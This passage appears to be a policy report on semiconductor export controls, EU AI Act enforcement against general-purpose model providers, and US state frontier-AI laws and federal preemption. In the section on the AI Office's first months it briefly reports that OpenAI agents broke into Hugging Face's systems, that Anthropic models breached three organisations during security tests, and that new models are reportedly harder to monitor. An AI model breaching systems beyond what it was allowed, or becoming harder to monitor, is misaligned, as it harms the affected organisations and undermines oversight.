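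Maintenance is the largest gap. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the American toolmakers KLA, Lam and Applied Materials may not service equipment in Chinese plants known to make advanced chips, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may. Without servicing, the machines already in those plants would slowly become less productive, so a country that stops new sales but allows servicing gives up much of its leverage.

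Chinese companies have also bought large amounts of chipmaking equipment legally. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times article. The article cites an estimate that Chinese plants now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses such machines to make AI processors for Huawei. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of the chips made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80%, so a plant needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. The controls have made advanced chips more expensive for China to produce but have not stopped production.

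### American jurisdiction over foreign-made machines

Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States can require a licence for foreign-made equipment that never enters its territory if American technology, software or tools went into making it. It applies the same kind of rule to finished AI chips, and in November 2026 it extended its controls to computing that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.

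The version for chipmaking equipment is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which the Commerce Department's export control agency issued that December. Suppose a company outside the United States wants to sell an advanced etching machine to a plant in China. It has to work through four questions:

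1. Is the machine one of the types that the rule specifies?
2. Does it have an American connection? It has one if the company made it directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment derives from them. A part from such a plant, such as a chip, is also enough.
3. Is the machine going to China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo?
4. Is the seller exempt?

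A separate rule covers more types of machine when a sale involves certain companies on the Entity List, an American blacklist. For that rule, the agency presumes that every chip in the world was made with at least one American tool. A foreign machine that contains even one chip, as nearly all modern equipment does, is therefore a warning sign that the seller may need an American licence.

The rule on machines going to China exempts companies shipping from countries on a published list, which includes the Netherlands and Japan, and companies shipping from any other country that has adopted equivalent controls. Neither exemption covers a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. The rule on blacklisted companies also generally exempts the listed countries, but their companies still need American licences to ship one category of equipment from certain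 other places.

The exemption gives governments a reason to impose their own controls. If the Dutch government controls a machine itself, ASML deals with Dutch officials, who can weigh Dutch interests. Otherwise, ASML might have to ask Washington for permission. The American import plan of 1783 had a similar fallback for states that appointed no customs collectors.

The bureau says the countries on its exemption list belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the legal authority to control the key equipment. Membership alone is not enough, since South Korea belongs to Wassenaar and was not on the list. The exemption therefore rewards a government for having suitable rules, without requiring it to show that it inspects exporters or prosecutes offenders.

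### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would put a deadline on this arrangement. Under the bill, the American government would first have to negotiate with allies for comparable controls. The journalist Arthur Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that it would have 150 days to do so, with an extension of up to 90 days under certain conditions. If diplomacy had failed by then and further delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions on foreign manufacturers itself.

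Those restrictions would cover new machines as well as repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese plants, and officials would normally refuse licences. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), a lead sponsor, argues that the same controls should apply to American and allied companies. It lists as targets all plants run by five Chinese firms, including Huawei and SMIC.

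The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. It calls the provisions on foreign companies unacceptable and insists that export control is a national decision, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). In early December 2026, Congress had not yet decided whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

The MATCH Act and the EU's 500 series are both ways to extend export controls without consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The EU entries apply only where governments have accepted them, whereas the MATCH Act would impose American standards on companies whose own governments had refused them.

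### How much discretion governments should keep

The Dutch prefer to judge each licence application separately, with good reason. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. The same kinds of machines can also make more advanced chips. A licensing officer can allow a machine for a car-chip plant and refuse it for an AI-chip plant. A ban on all sales to China would block both and could leave carmakers short of chips.

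National control also puts the decision with the people who will suffer the consequences. If China retaliates for a Dutch export ban, it will probably retaliate against Dutch or other European companies. Authorities that license a company for years also get to know its products and customers. The company's engineers may notice when they service a machine that the customer has moved it or changed its use, but a ban on servicing would end those visits.

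Case-by-case licensing also has a weakness. TrendForce points out that Chinese companies can put foreign equipment in plants for older chips that the controls do not directly cover. A licence for one use protects against other uses only if someone checks the machine after delivery, and China would have to allow those checks.

The stronger objection is that a government can honestly support the common aim and still have an incentive to write a rule that leaves out its most profitable exports. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimates that a full ban on servicing in China would cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15%. On its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be about €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion a year. The Netherlands would bear much of that cost, while every country that wants to slow China's chip industry would share the benefit. The American states had the same free-rider problem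 with requisitions.

Dassen also argues that tighter restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in this argument, but there is some evidence for it. The research firm Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, while foreign governments were tightening their controls. China was also subsidising those suppliers, so the controls cannot explain all of the growth. American jurisdiction has a similar limit. It depends on foreign toolmakers continuing to need American technology, and every new American demand gives them a reason to design their machines without it.

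Forcing allies to match US rules could also weaken the December 2024 exemption. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls and kept control of licensing decisions. If Congress takes those decisions away whenever it wants stricter rules, other governments have less reason to follow their example. The sponsors can fairly reply that allies have had years to close the gap on servicing. A published standard for keeping the exemption, which covers servicing and sets a date for each change, would partly address both complaints.

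## The European Union's AI Act, enforced partly in Brussels and partly by member states

The European Union leaves export licensing to its members, but it enforces part of its AI Act itself. The 2024 Act puts the European Commission, the EU's executive, in sole charge of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission acts through its AI Office. Member states supervise most other AI products on their own territory. Direct enforcement by the Commission has started much faster than indirect enforcement through member states.

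### Who supervises whom

Training compute determines which models the Commission supervises most closely. Under its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, meaning harm large enough to affect the whole Union. The provider must then also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. American state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

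According to a European Commission question-and-answer document, the Commission can change the threshold or add others by delegated act. If unopposed, a delegated act changes the threshold in all 27 member states at once. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold because of its capabilities, number of users or access to tools.

The Act treats a model differently from an AI system, which is a product, such as a chatbot, built on a model. National authorities were originally going to supervise nearly all AI systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved supervision of two groups of these systems to the AI Office.

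| What the Act covers | Supervisor | Power to enter premises |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office | None stated |
| AI systems from the same provider as the underlying model | AI Office | Yes, within the EU |
| AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office | Yes, within the EU |
| Most other AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | Yes, on their own territory |

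In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026), a researcher for the European Parliament, calls the division of enforcement between Brussels and member states a hybrid model. Marcelin reports scholars' view that the decentralised part is still the larger one, which could lead to uneven enforcement.

### Declaring a training run

The company with 10,000 H100s in the earlier calculation would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the thirtieth day, but its duty to notify the Commission begins sooner. Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify once its model meets the threshold or once it knows that the model will. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer is expected to estimate the total before the main run starts, since it has to reserve the chips in advance. The company may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this.

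The company makes the estimate itself. In November 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on such self-declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

If a company kept quiet about a large training run, the Commission would probably have to learn of it from someone else. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three reporting channels the AI Office has opened. Engineers and contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on another firm's model can complain about that firm. The third channel, for the general public, excludes complaints about model providers' duties and requires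 complainants to identify themselves. An engineer who worked on the run is therefore the most likely source. A panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the AI Office to a model that worries them.

### Information, access and premises

An investigation normally starts with a request for documents. The AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, but it must first consult the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative. Article 92 of the Act also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

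The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how far this access can go. The Commission may ask for:

- the source code and the weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- all the levels of access that the provider gives its own employees.

It may also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company cannot track what the evaluators do with the model.

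Neither text lets officials enter a provider's premises to investigate a general-purpose model. The Omnibus created a power of entry, but only for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Under Article 75a, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, officials may enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a warrant, the AI Office must apply to a national judge. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not question whether the inspection is needed.

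So the AI Office could search a company's office in Dublin over a chatbot, but would have to rely on requests when investigating whether the underlying model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This difference may matter less than it seems, because a power of entry would end at the EU's borders, many of the largest training runs take place in American data centres, and a company that refuses a request for access risks a fine. But a company could answer every request with consistent false records that probably only a site visit would expose.

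### Orders and fines

Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market on a provisional finding of infringement, before it opens formal proceedings.

None of these powers expressly authorizes stopping a training run, and they all depend on the European market. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that place models on the market in the Union, wherever they are based. A developer that kept a model out of Europe could train it at any scale and have few or no obligations to the Commission.

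The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum is more than 3%, so the rule can be hardest on small developers. A company with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to 15% of it. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's online text, lists the grounds for a fine: breaching the Act intentionally or negligently, failing to answer a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access, or failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested.

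Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company can then appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to act. Each investigative step restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, not counting time in court.

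### Collecting the money

The Commission has no bailiffs, so it needs national officials to collect from a company that will not pay. Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the two main EU treaties, sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission's decision is enforceable as it stands. No national court has to confirm that the company owes the money.
2. In the member state where the company has assets, an authority chosen by the government checks that the decision is authentic and attaches an enforcement order to it.
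3. The Commission takes the order to whichever body enforces civil debts there. That body can seize assets under the same national rules that apply to other debtors.
4. Only the EU's own Court may suspend enforcement, though national courts hear complaints that officials are carrying it out improperly.

National officials collect the Commission's fines but have no say over whether they are justified. To protect a company from a fine, a member state would have to obstruct its own courts openly, which Hamilton thought few governments would risk.

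Most large companies pay their fines, or give a bank guarantee while they appeal, because they want to keep doing business in Europe. Collecting from a company with no assets in the EU would be harder. Article 299 does not bind American courts, which have traditionally been unwilling to enforce foreign penalties. The Commission could then only threaten to close the European market to the company's models.

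### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. Before then, it depended on companies' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI agreed in May to open a new model to the Commission. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that from August the Commission would ensure it got access if needed. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported later that month that officials were going to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access in person.

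Two incidents in the summer gave the new powers an immediate use. OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests. According to Euronext, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents privately before the news became public.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in dealings with the AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on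 safety, transparency measures*.

One set of requests, about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it must not mislead if it does. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with a request.

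In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what providers told it. In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked for information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

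These steps came quickly, but requests for information are the mildest of the AI Office's powers. The November letter to EU leaders urged the Commission to follow them up with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the data-backup company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine would.

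### What the Act left to 27 governments

The Act required each member state to appoint at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on sale. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that test certain high-risk systems before sale. Each state also had to give these authorities enough money and qualified staff, and to write its own rules on penalties within the Act's limits.

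Most states missed the deadline:

- In September 2025, ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* counted seven countries that had named a market surveillance authority. France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Portugal had not.
- In March 2026, Marcelin found eight national contact points on the Commission's list. A slightly later copy of the list, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marks three of the eight as awaiting final adoption.
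- On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states with both kinds of authority, twelve with part of the arrangements in place and six with none.
- In November 2026, 16 states were still late, according to the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Slovakia and Hungary had no authority, and ten others had made only provisional choices.

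These counts measure slightly different things, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of change over time. By each count, most member states are behind schedule.

The governments had some excuses. A national authority needs a legal basis, which in many countries means an act of parliament. Germany was still consulting on a draft law in September 2025, as Technology's Legal Edge reported. While governments were preparing, the Omnibus also postponed the duties on most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A new authority would therefore have had less to do at first than its government had expected. But it would still have had to enforce the Act's bans on certain practices, which already applied, and the rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves, which took effect in August 2026. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), more than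 30 civil society groups blamed both the governments and the Commission, accusing the Commission of cheering the governments on as they missed their deadlines.

Money and staff are harder to provide than a legal basis. PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act* quotes a talk by Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, who said, "Most member states are almost broke." He added that regulators lose AI specialists to companies that pay far more, and that without these specialists regulators cannot understand what the companies tell them.

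Ireland was among the first to comply, and its design avoids some of these costs by using 15 existing regulators (Euronews, 2025). They include the central bank, the data protection commission and the office that surveys ships, according to Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight*. Each knows its own industry, but probably few had many AI engineers. The government planned a national AI office to coordinate them and give them shared access to technical experts.

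### Suing a government that does nothing

When a member state breaks EU law, the Commission can begin an infringement procedure, which moves slowly. The Commission first sends a letter of formal notice, and the government usually has two months to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion with another deadline. After that it can take the state to the Court of Justice. These cases are routine. In one round in September 2026, the Commission sent letters to all 27 states over pollution rules and to 26 over gas and hydrogen markets, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*.

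A first judgment only declares that the state has broken the law. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can return to the Court under Article 260 of the TFEU and ask for a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. The Court can impose a penalty in its first judgment when a state fails to report how it has put a directive into national law, but this exception does not cover the AI Act, which is a regulation and applies directly. A state with no AI authority can therefore be fined only after a second judgment.

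The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also required every state to appoint a regulator, by 17 February 2024. The Commission sent its first letters that April and in May 2025 decided to take Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to court. It has moved more slowly on the AI Act. Fifteen months after that law's deadline, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, was still asking the Commission to start formal proceedings. If it opened a case in January 2027 and moved as fast as it did under the Digital Services Act, the case would reach the Court in early 2028, and any fine would require a second judgment.

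The penalties can eventually be severe. The Commission opened a case over Hungary's asylum rules in December 2015, and the Court ruled against Hungary in December 2020. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission began deducting the money from EU funds due to Hungary.

The Hungarian case is good evidence against Hamilton's view of how a state can be punished, because a court fined a government and the EU collected the money without an army. But the process took more than eight years, and deductions work best against a country that receives a lot of EU money. Infringement proceedings may eventually get a national authority appointed, but they are far too slow to make it act on a particular training run, which lasts a few months.

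### A large market and a small budget

The European Parliament and Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) under Article 114 of the TFEU, the EU's power to make rules for the internal market, according to its preamble. The original Act rests mainly on the same article. This commerce power is strong because it lets the EU set one condition for selling a model to about 450 million people, and no member state can offer a developer easier access to that market.

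The EU's power to raise money is much weaker. It cannot impose an ordinary tax on companies or people when it needs revenue. Its treaties require the member states to agree unanimously on its sources of income, and each state must then approve the decision under its own constitution. The largest source is a contribution from each state in proportion to its national income. The EU also receives customs duties, which national officers collect at the border and from which their governments keep a quarter as a collection fee. The American import plan of 1783 had a similar design but failed because the states did not all consent to it. EU members agreed to their system long ago, and they pay reliably because the amounts are legally owed and late payments incur interest.

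The resulting budget is about 1% of the members' combined national income, and most of it goes to farming, poorer regions and other programmes. The AI Office has to compete for its share. When the Commission set the office up in 2024, it planned for just over 140 staff, including some who work on innovation and policy rather than enforcement. Even if all 140 were investigators, there would be fewer than five for each of the 30 or so companies that received the August requests on training content.

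Fines go into the EU's general budget, so even a large one would not help the AI Office directly. Article 75a lets the office recover the full cost of investigating an AI system, including staff costs, but only if the system breaks the rules. That money therefore cannot pay for routine checks of companies that turn out to be compliant. A regular fee could pay for them, like the one the Commission charges the largest online platforms for their own supervision under the Digital Services Act. Charging providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP would give the office income that grew with its work, and it would not have to wait for 27 governments to increase the budget. However, the fee would also give developers another reason to declare a compute total just below the threshold.

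### Whether Brussels should take over more

The best reason to centralise enforcement is that few people can test an advanced model. If each of the 27 states needed ten of them, Europe would have to find 270, and most would rarely have a model to examine. One office can put the same people on every case. It also lets a large developer deal with one regulator instead of 27, which is safer when the company has to give access to its model's weights, because each extra copy or connection is another chance for theft.

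Some governments also favour central oversight. Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, told ERR News that it would be the best solution, and that Estonia and the Finnish prime minister were leading efforts on the issue (*European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*). The argument was convenient for her, because the Commission had just criticised Estonia for its delay in setting up AI supervision. But it is reasonable for a country of 1.4 million people, which would otherwise have to pay for specialists it might seldom need.

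Distance is a problem for a central office when harm depends on local circumstances. An inspector who wants to know how a Slovak hospital uses a diagnostic system needs to speak Slovak and understand the hospital. Distance matters little for general-purpose models, because a model's weights and training compute are the same wherever it is used.

A more serious objection is that the Commission is open to political pressure. Under the Act, national market surveillance authorities are supposed to be independent, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which has many other dealings with the American government. According to the Financial Times, as Uuk summarises it, the Commission also wants Washington to join a global agreement on AI. It might decide not to fine an American developer because doing so would harm these other interests too much. No national authority could then impose the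 fine instead, because only the Commission enforces the rules on models.

The Commission's record so far suggests that it can withstand some of this pressure. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. National regulators also face pressure. Ireland collects a large part of its corporate tax from American technology companies, many of which have their European headquarters there. For years, critics have accused Ireland's data protection authority of being too slow to act against these companies.

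On balance, the case for central supervision is strong for the few companies that train the largest models and much weaker for AI systems in hospitals, schools and workplaces. The AI Office in Brussels has few staff, which is a reason to give it more people before giving it more duties. The Omnibus did the opposite in 2026 by adding two groups of AI systems to the office's work. It also allowed the office to ask a national authority to carry out inspections for it, and to borrow that authority's experts if the authority agrees, but six member states still had no such authority in November 2026.

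## Compute thresholds in American state law and the limits of federal power

The European Union orders its members to appoint AI regulators and can sue those that refuse. The American federal government has more power over money and companies than the EU does, but it cannot give the states such orders. It can tax, regulate commerce and penalise companies through its own agencies, powers that Congress lacked before 1789. Apart from its controls on chip exports, it has hardly used these powers on AI developers. Most of the binding American rules on the largest training runs come from California, New York and Illinois.

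The states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations began as a federal one. As Bernabei and colleagues recount, President Biden's executive order on AI made companies report their plans for training runs of that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it. California put the same threshold into law in September 2025.

### One threshold in three state laws

California's law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, define the term in almost the same words. With the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier,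 a company would need about 97,500 H100s to reach 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, compared with roughly 10,000 for the European threshold.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer," meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
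| Office in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
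| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In each state only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of any risks it has assessed from using its models internally. It does not need permission to train a model, and it chooses its own safety limits.

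The penalties are small. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the European maximum would be 3%.

The main penalty clauses also have a gap, because they apply only to large developers. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but has less than $500 million in revenue must still report incidents, yet it faces none of these penalties if it doesn't. A laboratory funded by investors could therefore train one of the world's largest models and pay no fine for concealing an incident.

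### What a state office can find out

None of the three laws expressly requires a developer to report how much compute it used. Companies that register in New York or Illinois disclose their owners, addresses and contacts, though the office responsible in each state can ask for more. New York's office can also write new reporting rules. None of the laws authorises any office to enter a data centre or examine a model's weights.

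The law firm Akerman argues that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois tries to fill this gap with auditors, whom the developer hires and pays. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Auditors can see whatever they reasonably need, but the developer may make them read it on site without taking notes. They check compliance with the framework and reporting duties, so a company that wrongly classified its training run as below 10²⁶ operations would never hire one. As in Europe, an employee is the most likely person to report such a run.

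New York and Illinois fund enforcement better than the EU does. They divide the cost of administering the law among the large developers, which gives the responsible office an income tied to its costs that the EU's AI Office lacks.

Revising the threshold is slower than in Europe. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, considering whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. Only the legislature can adopt those changes, and they would not affect the thresholds in New York or Illinois.

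California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from regulating frontier developers. A state can give its local governments orders that Congress cannot give a state.

### Why Congress cannot order a state to enforce its rules

If Congress adopted the 10²⁶ threshold and ordered every state to appoint inspectors for its data centres, the Supreme Court would almost certainly strike down the order because of three decisions known as the anti-commandeering cases.

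*New York v. United States* (1992) was about low-level radioactive waste. Only three states had disposal sites, and Congress wanted the others to build or share new ones. It let the three charge extra for outside waste, with part of the money going to states that met a timetable, and eventually refuse waste from states that fell behind. A state that had not arranged for disposal by 1996 would have to take ownership of its waste and accept liability for it. The Court upheld the first two measures and struck down the third because it let states choose only between two federal orders. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor drew on Hamilton's argument for governing individuals instead of states, and added that when the federal government forces a state to adopt an unpopular rule, voters blame state officials who had no choice. For the same reasons, Congress could not make Illinois choose between policing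 data centres and paying for the harm done by those data centres' models.

*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from legislatures to individual officials. A 1993 federal law required local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs sued and won, five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that the constituent states of Switzerland, Germany and the European Union carry out many of the central authority's laws, and that this may protect local freedom better than a large central bureaucracy. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that foreign practice was no guide to the American Constitution. The federal government opened its own background check system in 1998, and some states volunteered to run the checks themselves.

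In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot stop a state legislature from changing its law, just as it cannot order the legislature to pass one. Federal law had forbidden states to authorise sports betting, and New Jersey had repealed its ban on such betting at casinos and racetracks. To override state law, Congress must regulate private parties, by giving them either duties or rights.

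The anti-commandeering doctrine has limits. The Supreme Court held in *Testa v. Katt* (1947) that state courts must hear cases under federal law, and in *Reno v. Condon* (2000) that Congress can apply a general rule to states that carry on the regulated activity. A federal reporting rule could therefore cover CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, as it would a private cluster.

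### What Congress can do instead

Congress can regulate developers directly. Its commerce power easily covers companies that sell models nationwide, and its agencies can sue them in federal court. The usual constitutional limits on searching business premises and forcing companies to speak apply. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft that would use this power. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, would oversee them with $300 million over three years. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

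Congress can also override state law, which lawyers call preemption. The same draft would bar states for three years from legislating on how developers build AI systems. The wording matters after *Murphy*, because a bare order to state legislatures to pass no AI laws would be open to challenge. It would be much safer for Congress to give developers a right to train models subject only to federal rules, since the Court in *Murphy* approved a similar arrangement for airlines.

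Congress can take a gentler approach by letting states choose between regulating to a federal standard and having a federal agency regulate in their place. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for coal mining in 1981. It works only if the agency has enough staff to step in, because a state that expects no federal regulation can decline without consequence.

The last method is to attach conditions to federal grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court required such conditions to be clear, relate to the purpose of the grant and not amount to compulsion. South Dakota stood to lose less than 0.5% of its budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, stood to lose all their Medicaid money, which was over 10% of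 an average state's budget. The Court called that coercion. A lawful grant condition therefore has to be small enough for a determined state to refuse.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

Since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried to stop state AI laws without a new statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), an executive order of 11 December told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge the laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme not used to build networks.

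The funding threat has two legal weaknesses. Congress sets the conditions on federal grants, and a president needs statutory authority to add one. A court might also doubt that AI safety rules have enough to do with broadband, though the administration can argue that AI services depend on fast networks. The threat did not deter the two states that followed California. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July.

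In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original act, and no court had yet ruled. The suits may have contributed to the state's decision, but they produced no judgment that other states would have to follow.

In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's as preempted wherever the law conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law. The group has the stronger argument unless a statute gives the commission that power, because a policy statement does not itself make law.

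Congress could settle the matter but has struggled to do so. In 2025 the Senate rejected a broad ban on state AI laws 99 to 1. The White House asked again for a national standard in March 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what the three state laws require.

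The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Under this approach, called a floor, if federal law required audits and gave companies 15 days to report an incident, somebody would have to decide whether a state law with a 72-hour deadline and no audits was weaker. Comparing the laws clause by clause would keep the state's deadline, but comparing them as a whole might not. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they need to end debate on most bills, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

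### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it does not legally bind the companies or override any state law.

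The accord could still have some legal effect through the states. A company that falsely claimed to follow it might break California's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Illinois also lets developers comply with its law by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated, which can be a guidance document. If a federal agency turned the accord into guidance with audit and incident-reporting requirements as strict as those in Illinois, the state could designate it. A company that chose this route and then broke the guidance would be violating Illinois law. Illinois would be enforcing the federal standard voluntarily, since Congress cannot order a state to do so.

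### How far one state can reach

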